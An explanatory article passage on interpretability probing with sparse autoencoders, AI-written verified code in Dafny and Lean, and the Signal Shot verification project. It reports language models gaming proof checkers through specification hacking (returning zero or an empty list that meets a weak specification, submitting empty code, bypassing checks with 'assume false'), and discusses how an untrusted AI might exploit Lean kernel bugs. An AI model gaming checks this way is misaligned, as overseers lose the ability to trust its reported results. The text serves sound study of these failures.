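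The researchers had expected this and hoped for better results in four harder conditions:

| Condition | What they changed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Five methods, with and without autoencoder probes |
| Imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples were "yes" | The same |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | One autoencoder probe against logistic regression |
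| Shifted data | Eight test sets unlike the training data, such as translated text | The same |

Autoencoder probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any level of scarcity, imbalance or label noise, and often did worse than logistic regression on shifted data. In one such case, a latent that Kantamneni and colleagues had labelled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99 where guessing gives 0.5. On French translations its score fell to 0.64 because it didn't respond to the French phrase. The label fit the examples it was based on, but those examples didn't show that the latent only worked in certain languages.

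### Why the baselines matter

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes. They used a single dataset and took each latent's highest value across the whole text, rather than just its value at the last token. For a fair comparison, they did the same with the raw activations. But a single raw activation usually means little, so its highest value is a poor summary of a text.

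Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced the illusion. Autoencoder probes that read only the last token beat the standard methods on 2.2% of datasets. In a test on 60 datasets, probes that used the highest values across all tokens did so on 19.6%. That figure fell to 8.7% when the researchers added a stronger competitor that learns which tokens of the raw activations to focus on.

The same thing happened when they used latents to find mistakes in data. One latent responded to ungrammatical sentences, including many that a standard grammar dataset labels as correct. Three language models, voting by majority, judged a quarter of the labels in a sample from that dataset to be wrong. The researchers found that ordinary logistic regression also flagged such sentences, so the discovery did not require an autoencoder. The latent still classified the mislabelled sentences considerably better than logistic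 regression did, perhaps because it had not been trained on the wrong labels.

In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the paper, the researchers say that promising results kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong alternative, although they "really wanted SAEs to win!" In the paper, they also acknowledge that probing is only one use of SAEs, and that even a perfect list of a model's features might not help much with it.

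### Laboratories that left and laboratories that stayed

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. As a result, the team made fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority. The two studies aren't fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

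Research in 2026 raised doubts about the latents themselves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. Probes using five latents from these autoencoders scored only 3–8% below probes using fully trained ones, so a good probing score is little evidence that training found the right directions. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders can behave alike without finding the same features. In one comparison, training on a tenth of the data gave a single-latent probing score of 0.797, compared with 0.805 for the full amount.

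In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) defended sparse autoencoders. They argue that many concepts lie on curved shapes, which autoencoders break into overlapping pieces. Two training runs may divide the same curve differently, and adjusting a single piece pushes the activations off the curve. On this view, the earlier failures come from reading latents one at a time, and researchers should look for groups of them, as Engels and colleagues did with weekdays. This explains unstable latents well but doesn't yet make them more useful. Bhalla and colleagues call the search for groups unreliable, though the best option for now.

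They also cite practical uses, including debugging deployed models and suggesting biomarkers from a model trained on epigenetic data. Li and colleagues describe an exercise in which Anthropic researchers gave a language model a hidden objective and challenged other teams to identify it. One team quickly succeeded by finding latents that were active when the model discussed worrying behaviour, then looking up the training examples that activated them.

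In these cases the investigators didn't know in advance what they were looking for, so they had no labelled examples to train a probe on. Autoencoders are probably most useful in such cases, which the 113 datasets didn't test. But these uses also need strong baselines. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) compared an autoencoder with simpler methods on a model of how patients' diseases develop. The autoencoder had 18.3 active units on average and the simpler methods about 14, and the paper acknowledges that its comparisons don't show an advantage at equal sparsity.

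### How far this is from reading a whole model

Engels, Michaud and colleagues wrote in 2024 that turning a language model into a verifiable program would require identifying the model's true variables. If an autoencoder reconstructs only part of the activations, a proof about its latents applies to a slightly different model, and the missing part could contain the behaviour the proof was supposed to rule out.

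The group's account of how a language model works is incomplete even for addition, the case it understands best. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 4,587 of GPT-J's neurons, about 1%, were enough to get 80% of the test sums right. They fitted a formula to the input of each of those neurons. When they replaced the real values with the formulas' values, the model performed about 75% as well.

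## 2024–2026: Language models that write code with proofs

The formulas for GPT-J's neurons only approximate addition, which a few lines of code can do perfectly. From 2024, Tegmark and his students worked more on getting language models to write such programs and prove them correct.

### Adding a proof, and writing the program as well

Tan gives this small example in Dafny. It adds the whole numbers from 1 to `n`.

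```
method SumN(n: nat) returns (s: nat)
  ensures s == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  var i := 0;
  s := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
    invariant s == i * (i + 1) / 2
  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i;
  }
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification. The two `invariant` lines do nothing when the program runs. They are hints, and Dafny reasons about the loop's earlier passes using only what they state. Both hold at the start, when `i` and `s` are 0. Each pass preserves the second because

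$$\frac{i(i+1)}{2}+(i+1)=\frac{(i+1)(i+2)}{2}.$$

When the loop stops, `i` is at least `n`, and by the first invariant it is at most `n`. So `i` equals `n`, and substituting `n` for `i` in the second invariant gives the specification.

Researchers give language models two tasks of this kind. In verification, the model receives the program without its hints and has to restore them. In vericoding, it receives only the specification and has to write both the program and its hints.

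Bursuc and colleagues normally gave the model five attempts at each vericoding task. Their software sends the model a file with a gap where the program belongs, inserts the model's answer and runs Dafny. Suppose the first answer to the task above leaves out the line `0 <= i <= n`. Without it, Dafny can't prove that `i` is at most `n` when the loop ends, so it rejects the answer. The software sends back the failed file with the error message, the model adds the missing line, and Dafny accepts the second attempt. The model may also rewrite the program itself if that makes the proof easier.

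The software also searches each answer for code that would bypass the checker, such as `assume false` in Dafny, which lets anything be proved, or `sorry` in Lean, which marks a proof as missing. The model can't weaken the specification because its answer goes only into the hole.

These checks allow the model to skip the loop and copy the formula from the specification, writing `s := n * (n + 1) / 2`. Copying is fine here, since it gives a faster program, but it doesn't show that the model can program. Bursuc and colleagues partly prevented copying by marking some functions in the specifications as "ghost", which means a running program can't call them.

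### DafnyBench, and a rise from 68% to 96%

*DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues, 2024) tested verification alone. The team came from Harvard, MIT and elsewhere, and Tegmark was the last author. They collected 782 Dafny programs that already verified, 556 of them from GitHub, and deleted the hints without marking their positions. Each model had ten attempts and saw Dafny's error message after every failure.

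| Model | Programs verified |
|---|---|
| None | 26.9% |
| CodeLlama (7 billion parameters) | 28.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o | 59.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 67.8% |

Dafny verified over a quarter of the programs without any hints. If Claude 3 Opus also succeeded on all of those, its success rate on the programs that needed hints was about 56%. The best models solved about 54% of the programs on the first try and levelled off near 65% after five tries, so they were making little use of the error messages. They also did worse on longer programs and on programs that needed more hints.

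Tan repeated the test in 2025 with newer models, and Bursuc and colleagues report that success had risen from 68% to 96%. However, the 96% counts every program that at least one of seven models could verify, while the 68% is for one model. The best single model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 89%. That is a fairer comparison, and still a large gain for little more than a year. Some of the gain may come from memorization, because the programs had been on GitHub with their hints since 2023 at the latest, and Loughridge and colleagues had warned that models might have trained on them. By June 2026, one system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, *AxDafny* (2026), verified 92.7%.

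### 12,504 specifications

The Beneficial AI Foundation and Tegmark's MIT group published the vericoding benchmark in September 2025. It contains 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, of which 10,868 passed the team's quality checks. The team drew the specifications from programming exercises, earlier verification benchmarks and the documentation of NumPy, a mathematical library, and wrote a small set on arithmetic with very large numbers. Language models translated many of the specifications from one language to another. The team then tested nine models without any special training, which cost about $25,000.

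| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The last column shows the published success rates of 82%, 44% and 27%. The Lean figure also leaves out 4,006 tasks that the team reported separately because their specifications were weaker. GPT-5 solved 38% of those.

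Models could usually write a plausible program. They failed on the proof, and more often when their solutions were long. The length of the specification was a poor predictor of difficulty, since even a short statement, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, can be hard to prove. Adding an English description to the formal specification didn't help.

Bursuc and colleagues then read a sample of the successful solutions, five for each language and source. They judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated, so roughly a quarter of these proofs established something other than what the exercise intended. In one Lean task the program was supposed to sort a list and remove duplicates. The specification, put into words, was this:

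```
x is in the result   exactly when   x is in the input
                                    and the result contains x exactly once
the result is in order
```

A model wrote code that returns the empty list for every input and proved the code correct. The first condition holds for every `x` because no `x` is in the empty list and no `x` appears in it exactly once. For the input `[5, 3, 5, 2, 3, 3, 9, 0, 123]`, the list `[3, 9]` would also pass, as would any other selection that is in order and has no repeats. The file included the right answer for this input in a commented-out test, and running that test would have exposed the mistake.

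### Why Dafny's 82% is not three times Lean's 27%

Some of the gap between the languages comes from the tools. In Lean, the model has to write out many steps that Dafny's solver fills in automatically. Verus programs use the computer's own number types, so a proof must also show that no sum grows too large for its type. Bursuc and colleagues say that most of the Lean in the models' training data was probably mathematics. A person working in Lean can see what remains to be proved after every step, whereas the models were shown this five times per task.

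The tasks differ too. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoVeri*, compare the benchmark to giving one student an easy exam and another a hard one, since a task may demand full correctness in one language and only a check on array bounds in another. They wrote specifications for 77 textbook algorithms by hand, with the same meaning in all three languages. After a program verified, a language model judged whether it really used the algorithm requested. The second figure in each cell is what remained after that:

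| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 rounds of repair | 49.4% → 42.9% | 14.3% → 11.7% | 23.4% → 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 15 rounds of repair | 55.8% → 40.3% | 26.0% → 24.7% | 9.1% → 7.8% |

Dafny is still by far the easiest, so its lead wasn't due only to easier test problems. Verus and Lean are harder to rank because Gemini did far better in Verus, while Codex did at least as well in Lean. Some of the rejected programs bypassed the checker, for example by assuming a contradiction. Others were correct but used a simpler, slower method than the one requested, a much smaller fault.

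Zhao and colleagues concluded that easy tasks had inflated the earlier scores. They also found that the better models had learned to use error messages. Gemini's success rate in Dafny nearly tripled over 15 rounds, whereas the 2024 models had stopped improving after five.

Scores on the easier material have risen quickly. In 2025, the best model solved 15.3% of VERINA, a set of Lean tasks on algorithms and data structures in the vericoding benchmark. Tan reports that GPT-5.3 Codex solved 62.6% by May 2026, in a somewhat different set-up. Stronger models have appeared since, so the best possible score by the end of the year was probably higher.

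A verified program can still be useless for reasons its specification doesn't cover. *AxDafny* also tackled problems from programming competitions, and on those of medium difficulty it verified 52 programs out of 100. Six of the 52 passed the competition's own tests. The proofs were sound but didn't cover speed, and 44 of the programs were too slow. The other two used too much memory.

### Training a model on Dafny's verdicts

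A proof checker can also be used to train a language model. It is inexpensive to run, can grade any number of attempts, and gives the same grade however confidently the model explains its answer. Tan's thesis used Dafny this way to train Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

For each task the model writes eight programs. A program scores 1 if Dafny verifies it, 0.1 if it only compiles and 0 otherwise. Training makes a program with score $r_i$ more or less likely in the future according to

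$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the eight scores. If two programs verify and six don't compile, $\mu$ is 0.25 and $\sigma$ about 0.43. The two successes get +1.73 each and the six failures −0.58. If all eight score the same, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from the task. This is a serious problem with hard tasks. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will produce at least one success in a group of eight only about 8% of the time. Partial credit for compiling gives it something to learn from in the meantime.

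Tan trained the model on 618 programming exercises and tested it on 265 others. Its average score on the test exercises rose from 0.022 to 0.581 at the best point in training. In the thesis's abstract, Tan reports this as a rise in "verified reward" from 2.2% to 58.1%. These percentages are not pass rates, because programs that compiled but failed verification earned a tenth of a point. The share that verified at the best point was between 53% and 58%.

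### A valid proof that zero is not negative

Then Tan read some of the programs. They had become short and repetitive. This is the model's complete solution to an exercise called Cowbell Packing, in simplified notation:

```
specification:  for every valid input, the answer is at least 0
program:        answer 0
```

Dafny correctly accepts the program, because the specification requires only that it return a non-negative number for every valid input, and it does. A program that always returned 7 would also meet this specification. Someone who received this code with its certificate would know that the answer is never negative, but not whether it solves the cowbell-packing problem.

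In another exercise, the specification defined a function that computes the required area of a farm, $ab-a-b+1$, and the model's program just called that function. The program gives the right answers, but the model received the full reward without solving the problem itself, which trained it to look for a function to call.

Tan calls both habits specification hacking. Filters against cheating can't catch them, because the model left the specifications alone and used none of the forbidden commands. Tan's evidence is a log of five exercises at each checkpoint, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from such habits.

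The remedy was better data. Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark for difficulty, how faithfully the specification matched the exercise, and how much of the solution the specification gave away. This left 1,149 tasks, about half. The filter is sensible, but it relies on one language model's ratings to choose which specifications are good enough to train another, and a proof checker can't verify those ratings.

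On the filtered tasks, the same training did much worse. The average score on test tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097. Tan next let the model make four attempts and read Dafny's errors between them, with a smaller reward for later successes. The pass rate reached 31.1%.

The abstract overstates what the experiment can show when it attributes an improvement from 9.7% to 31.1% to multi-turn training. The 31.1% came from a different model, with 30 billion parameters, that had four attempts instead of one, and the 9.7% is an average score with partial credit. Tan says in the thesis that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra turns. A cleaner comparison is with the larger model's pass rate before the training, which was 5.4% with the same four attempts.

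The model also learned little about repairing proofs. Of 90 successful runs in the validation logs, 87 succeeded on the first attempt. After a first failure during training, the model submitted empty or nearly empty code more than half the time. One of the few real repairs involved a program that had to find the largest number in a list. Its first invariant included the condition that the running maximum equals the first entry, which fails as soon as a larger entry appears. On the fourth attempt, the model wrote instead that the maximum is among the entries seen so far and that none of them exceeds it, and Dafny accepted this.

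### Splitting up proofs in Lean

The other half of Tan's thesis organises the model's search for a proof without changing the model. Tegmark and Omohundro had expected AI to make proofs manageable by splitting them into parts, and Tan's system does this in Lean. It first tries to generate a complete proof. If Lean rejects it, a model drafts an outline with unproved intermediate claims, and the system tries to prove each claim separately, splitting it again if necessary. It then combines the proofs and has Lean check the whole.

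One task was to join two lists and prove that the result's length is the sum of the two lengths, that the first list's entries come first, and that the second list's entries follow in order. Asking for the whole proof and then for corrections failed, but the system proved the three claims one at a time and combined them.

Tan compared several versions on 26 tasks left over from an earlier run that had failed on them, using GPT-5.3 Codex throughout:

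| Method | Solved | Calls to the model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attempts with repair | 12 (46.2%) | 159 | $18.85 |
| The same, with Lean search and inspection tools | 6 (23.1%) | 56 | not recorded |
| Splitting, with tools | 17 (65.4%) | 3,194 | $43.51 |
| Splitting, with a model that reviews progress | 18 (69.2%) | 3,231 | $132.69 |

The increase from 46.2% to 69.2% represents six more tasks solved, at about $19 for each additional one. The exact size of the gain is uncertain with only 26 tasks, and Tan notes that some costs weren't fully recorded. In the second row, giving the model more tools without a plan for using them halved its successes. A version with both the tools and the reviewer solved seven of 42 VERINA tasks that simpler methods had failed to solve. On Dalek-Bench, whose tasks come from a real cryptography library, it did no better than direct attempts.

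### Machine proof in mathematics

Both benchmark papers justify their optimism by analogy with mathematics, where AI had already proved most of Metamath's theorems. The analogy looks stronger now. Tan cites Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Aristotle also solved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for decades, and wrote the proofs in Lean.

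Because Lean checks every step of such a proof, mathematicians can accept it without trusting Aristotle. This supports one premise of the provably safe AI proposal, that people can check a proof far more easily than anyone can find it, even when an AI found the proof after people had failed to. Aristotle's success also supports the forecast that AI would take over the work of proving, at least in mathematics. Software may lag behind. Tan points out that there is far less verified code than formal mathematics to learn from, and that a program and its proof have to change together. We also can't predict the cost of verifying an ordinary company's code from success on mathematical problems.

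These results leave open another premise, that a formal statement will capture what people want from a real system. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, has an unusually good specification. It states that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy

$$a^n+b^n=c^n\qquad\text{for any whole number } n>2 .$$

Mathematicians agree on what this means, so anyone who receives a Lean proof of it needs to check only that the statement and a few definitions in the file match that meaning, however long the proof is. The exercises that Tan's model exploited had specifications just as short, and about half the Dafny tasks failed a rough quality check, even though these were exercises with known answers. A requirement such as "do no harm" has no agreed statement to compare the file with.

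## 2025–2026: Verifying the code of Signal, and what must still be trusted

Secure messaging is easier to specify than "do no harm", because cryptographers already have precise definitions of what it requires. On 20 April 2026, the Beneficial AI Foundation (BAIF) and the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, challenged researchers to verify the messaging app Signal. They announced the project, Signal Shot, at a workshop in Paris. The verification company Cryspen co-hosted the workshop and described it in *Software Verification in Lean* (2026). The project aims to prove that both the design of Signal's encryption and the code that implements it are secure. BAIF is also paying for proof work, according to Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*.

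### What the proofs have to cover

Other apps also use Signal's encryption rules, which protect messages that billions of people exchange every day, as Signal's Connell and Schmidt (2025) write in *Signal Protocol and Post-Quantum Ratchets*. Two phones first agree on a secret key in a "handshake". A "ratchet" then keeps replacing the key. In the simplest kind of ratchet, each phone computes the next key with a function $H$ that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse:

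$$k_{n+1}=H(k_n).$$

It then deletes the old key. A thief who copies $k_5$ can't work back to $k_4$, so earlier messages stay secret, a property called forward secrecy. But the thief can compute $k_6$ and every later key. Phones running Signal therefore keep mixing in fresh secrets, so that eventually the thief can no longer compute the new keys. Cryptographers call this post-compromise security.

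A proof about this design assumes that the phone deletes $k_4$. If a bug leaves a copy in memory, the proof is still valid but the old messages are exposed. Signal Shot therefore has several stages, which Shaowei Lin presented in the launch slides by Tegmark and BAIF. In the first, some researchers model the protocols and possible attackers and prove security properties, while others verify individual functions in Signal's code. In the next, researchers prove that the functions carry out the protocols. The last covers how the app manages sessions and what happens when several protocols run together.

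Signal was already using some formal verification. In *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, Cryspen described proofs about the core of a new ratchet that Signal introduced in 2025. The proofs run automatically and flag changes that could, for instance, make the code crash. Cryspen added that verifying all of Signal's code was "still some distance away".

### From Rust to Lean

Signal's engineers wrote the code in the programming language Rust. A tool called Aeneas translates each Rust function into a Lean function, including the ways the original could crash or run forever. People then write a specification in Lean, AI agents can write the proof, and Lean checks it. Jure Kukovec, who presented this pipeline at the launch, said that people also review the proofs to make sure others can read and maintain them.

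Microsoft uses the same pipeline for its own cryptographic library and has released verified code for two standard algorithms, as it explains in *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a similar project for the Ethereum Foundation, in which Aristotle was one of two AI systems that wrote the proofs.

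BAIF's most developed example is curve25519-dalek, a Rust library that Signal uses for elliptic-curve cryptography. The library calculates modulo the prime $p=2^{255}-19$. Such numbers are too long for a 64-bit processor to handle in one piece, so the library stores each as five 64-bit pieces, which stand for

$$\mathrm{value}(a)=a_0+2^{51}a_1+2^{102}a_2+2^{153}a_3+2^{204}a_4 .$$

The pieces are like digits in base $2^{51}$. A digit needs only 51 bits, and the 13 spare bits let the program do several additions before it has to carry.

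To carry, the program splits each piece into a remainder and an excess, $a_i=r_i+2^{51}c_i$, and adds the excess to the next piece. The last excess has no next piece to go to. It stands for $2^{255}c_4$, and since $2^{255}=p+19$, the program can add $19c_4$ to the first piece instead. The new pieces are

$$r_0+19c_4,\quad r_1+c_0,\quad r_2+c_1,\quad r_3+c_2,\quad r_4+c_3 .$$

The same trick works with two decimal digits and the prime 97, because 100 = 97 + 3. The pieces 25 and 47 stand for 25 + 470 = 495, and their excesses are 2 and 4. The new pieces are 5 + 3 × 4 = 17 and 7 + 2 = 9, which stand for 17 + 90 = 107. Both 495 and 107 leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 97.

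The result is smaller but not fully tidied up, since 107 is more than 97 and 17 isn't a single digit. The specification has to allow for this. The one Kukovec presented places no conditions on the input and requires the output to be equal modulo $p$ and within certain bounds. With bounds that fit the method above, it would be:

```
for all 64-bit numbers a0, a1, a2, a3, a4:
    carry(a) finishes without an error
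    value(carry(a)) = value(a)  modulo p
    every piece of carry(a) is less than 2^52
    value(carry(a)) is less than 2p
```

A function that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the second line, and one that always returned zeros would satisfy the bounds, so the specification needs both.

In the proof, subtracting the new value from the old one cancels every excess except the last, leaving $2^{255}c_4-19c_4=c_4p$, a multiple of $p$. Each excess is at most $2^{13}-1=8{,}191$, so no piece exceeds $2^{51}+155{,}628$, well below $2^{52}$. The bound on the whole value follows in the same way. The proof covers all $2^{320}$ possible inputs.

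### Slow progress, then 6.5 million lines

Tan turned the Lean version of this project into Dalek-Bench, a test for AI. In each of its 190 tasks, a model must prove that one function meets its specification. Most tasks also include intermediate claims to guide the model, which it must prove too. There are 4,933 of these claims in all. Tan included only theorems whose proofs didn't depend on unproved ones, so the project must have finished about 190 main theorems by May 2026. In BAIF's parallel project using Verus, an undated count in *Formally Verifying Dalek Elliptic Curve Cryptography* shows 43 of 84 specifications proved.

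Unlike most vericoding exercises, these tasks require a model to navigate a large existing project with its own definitions and previously proved facts. The 19 tasks about constants have five intermediate claims in total, while the 20 about one form of the curve have 1,163. A model could therefore pass a tenth of the benchmark by proving only facts about constants. Tan calls the first results weak and thinks the system needs better ways to judge whether a proof attempt is making progress and when to use its tools.

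Six months later, a much better-resourced team at Google made far more progress. In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues proved that Signal's handshake and ratchets, as implemented in its main library, provide properties including forward secrecy and post-compromise security. A person guided the AI agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof without human help. (Google DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, gives the figure as "over three million".) The researchers describe their proofs as the first to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol.

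Signal Shot had planned to make that connection in its second stage. The result is Google's, although BAIF also lists Sam Schlesinger, who worked on it, as a Signal Shot collaborator. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the researchers verified a test program for one-to-one conversations, not all of Signal's library.

### The trusted base

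The 6.5 million lines depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. At 350 lines an afternoon, the rate suggested earlier for a proof checker, someone could read those in about 74 afternoons. Reading the proofs at the same rate would take 50 years. Verification has greatly reduced how much people have to check, but they could still miss a mistake in 26,000 lines.

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof to tell us something about the real system. It differs between the two projects because BAIF proves things about translated Rust code and Google about the machine code that the processor runs:

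| What has to be right | BAIF | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | yes | yes |
| Aeneas's translation from Rust to Lean | yes | not used |
| The compiler that turns Rust into machine code | yes | no |
| A formal description of the processor's instructions | not used | yes |
| The processor itself | yes | yes |
| The model of what an attacker can do | yes, for security claims | yes |
| Lean | yes | yes |

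With Google's approach, people no longer have to trust two large programs, since a compiler error would show up in the machine code. They must instead trust the description of the processor.

BAIF's approach has further gaps. In *Curve25519-dalek*, the foundation explains that it sometimes edits the Rust code so that Aeneas can translate it, and records the changes publicly. It also has to assume that outside code called by the library behaves as described. The Verus version had 48 axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. In a code change, the contributor astefano sorted the justifications for these axioms into types, including published standards, research papers and tests. BAIF's VeriLib website is meant to make such assumptions easy to find. It shows which functions have specifications and proofs, and flags every axiom or missing proof with the reason for it.

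Bugs outside the proved code can matter even when the proofs are right. A Hacker News discussion describes a researcher who looked for bugs in a program proved correct in Lean and found two, neither in the proved code. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, which no specification had ruled out. The other was in the C++ software that Lean programs need to run.

The attacker model is harder to check than any of the code, because it is a guess about what attackers will do. When someone starts a Signal chat, the app asks Signal's server for the other person's public key. Trail of Bits (2026) explains that a compromised server could supply an attacker's key instead. The app would then encrypt every message correctly, but for the attacker, and a proof that only the key's holder can read the messages would still be true. In August 2026, Signal introduced an automatic check for swapped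 keys, with three outside auditors, one run by Trail of Bits.

Attacker models also go out of date. Signal added its new ratchet in 2025 because future quantum computers might solve the mathematical problems that secure the older ratchets. A proof that assumed these problems were hard would still be valid, but it would not show that messages are safe from an attacker with such a computer.

### When the proof checker is wrong

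De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, recommended the system in *Why Lean?*, his slides for Signal Shot, partly because the kernel that checks its proofs is small and several independent kernels exist. Klaus and colleagues wrote in May that because the kernel checks every proof, "AI output cannot compromise soundness".

In July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. It exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of the statement "False", and Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of his report, according to Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Anyone exploiting the bug could have certified a broken carrying function, or any other program, as with `assume false` in Dafny.

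The obvious defence, running a second, independent checker, can also fail. A checker called nanoda didn't have this bug, but it had recently had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both, as Lean's developers acknowledge in *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Six days earlier, they had fixed another kernel bug, found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (*Lean 4.32.1*). *Lean 4.34.0* fixed three more in September, all three found by using AI to attack the kernel.

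These bugs hardly affect ordinary mathematics, since nobody is likely to write such a proof by accident. They matter much more for Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, in which people run an untrusted AI's code once a small program has checked the accompanying proof. The AI might look for such bugs. Using AI to find them first should make the kernel safer, but finding five in two months suggests that the kernel was not small enough to guarantee its correctness. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the mathematics blog Xena, also advises running extra tests before relying on AI-generated Lean code.

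### A language with nine commands

Tegmark mentions the July bug in *Defining the mathematical family tree with a minimal programming language* (2026), a paper about MLISP, a language he created around 2018. MLISP has nine commands, each a single character. He uses it to define mathematical structures, such as the whole numbers with addition, without relying on a much more complicated ordinary programming language.

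MLISP has only one basic object, `0`, and one way to build others, which is to pair two objects. The number 1 is the pair (0, 0), 2 is (0, 1), 3 is (0, 2) and so on, so taking the second half of a number's pair subtracts one. The whole program for subtracting `j` from `i` is `jibjbfid`:

| Characters | What they do |
|---|---|
| `j` | put `j` on a stack |
| `ib` | add the second half of `i`, which is `i` − 1 |
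| `jb` | add the second half of `j`, which is `j` − 1 |
| `f` | run this same program on those two numbers |
| `i` | add `i` |
| `d` | if `j` is a pair, return the result of `f`; otherwise return `i` |

To compute 3 − 1, the program computes 2 − 0 instead. Since 0 isn't a pair, it returns 2. It evaluates only the branch that `d` selects, so it doesn't call itself forever.

An MLISP interpreter written in MLISP is only 195 characters long, so people can read all of it. Tegmark argues that this makes the definitions easier to understand and less exposed to bugs in larger languages. But he uses Lean to verify MLISP and the theorems about his structures, so anyone relying on those proofs still has to trust Lean. The language is mainly a teaching tool, and nobody has used it on Signal. It wouldn't remove much of what people have to trust there, because a description of a modern processor has to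 cover its many instructions in any language.

### What a verified messenger would mean for AI

If researchers finish verifying Signal, they will have shown that AI can prove important properties of software that people actually use. Whether it could was one of the main doubts about Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 proposal, and Google's result has already answered much of it for cryptography. The proofs would also offer some protection against hostile AI. If the trusted base was sound, no AI, however clever, could read messages by exploiting a bug that the proofs rule out. It might still read them through another app on the phone, or persuade the recipient to forward them.

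This kind of success would not show how to control the AI itself. Signal's engineers wrote its code to carry out a protocol they already understood, whereas nobody designed the rules inside a language model or can state everything it should and shouldn't do. As with any verified program, the proofs also would not show whether the AI that wrote them was trustworthy. Verified encryption protects harmful users too. If two AI agents used Signal to plan something harmful, they could rely on the same proofs that nobody could break the encryption to find out.

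## 2023–2026: How Tegmark's public case changed after Life 3.0

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark described twelve futures with advanced AI and left readers to choose among them. By October 2025 he wanted governments to prohibit superintelligence, which most of those futures include. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran the campaigns, and Tegmark drew on his MIT group's work to argue for them.

In 2017 Tegmark treated superintelligence as something people might well build and should prepare for, and he asked for more safety research rather than a halt. He told The Verge that "nothing in the laws of physics" rules out machines much smarter than us (*A physicist on why AI safety is ‘the most important conversation’*). On the radio programme Science Friday, he discussed how such machines might change work and justice, and what society might look like in 10,000 years.

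### The pause letter

In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the developers refused. The letter criticized a race to build AI systems that nobody, including their makers, can "understand, predict, or reliably control". Tegmark's MIT group was working that year on understanding AI systems, in part by studying networks that could only add numbers modulo 59.

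The people who signed the letter had different reasons. Elon Musk feared for humanity's survival, while the AI critic Gary Marcus worried about AI-written propaganda. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, whose paper the letter cited, objected to the letter's priorities. Mitchell said it took questionable ideas for granted and that ignoring the harm AI was already doing was a privilege. As Musk had predicted when he signed, the companies didn't pause.

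### Illegal without safety bounds

By December 2023 Tegmark was asking for a lasting rule instead of a six-month pause. In his talk that month, he said that AGI without "quantitative safety bounds at least" should be illegal, and compared it to selling a drug with no figures on how many patients will suffer side effects. He had first said "provable" bounds, which is a much stricter requirement, since a drug trial measures how often patients come to harm without proving that the next patient will be safe.

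To argue that the rule was realistic, Tegmark cited a binary addition program that his group had extracted from a small network and proved correct in Dafny. He said the policy was easier to defend because this showed that the approach was "not impossible". The example demonstrates that it is possible to get from a trained network to proved code, but it provides very little evidence about bounds for AGI.

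The policy doesn't really depend on the research, however. A regulator can refuse a drug even if a proper trial would be very hard to run. The research does affect how restrictive the rule is, because a licence requirement amounts to a ban if companies can't produce safety bounds.

### Tools instead of a successor

In November 2024 Tegmark told a technology conference in Lisbon that people shouldn't build AGI at all, according to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024). He recommended "tool AI", capable AI that stays under human control and is used for set purposes. At the same conference a year later, he explained the difference between the two in terms of three powers: intelligence in some field, generality and autonomy, according to Web Summit's summary, *The 95% AI*. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman at one job. A self-driving car acts on its own but only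 drives. Tegmark thinks tools like these, which have one or two of the powers, can deliver most of what people want from AI, but a system with all three could replace people entirely.

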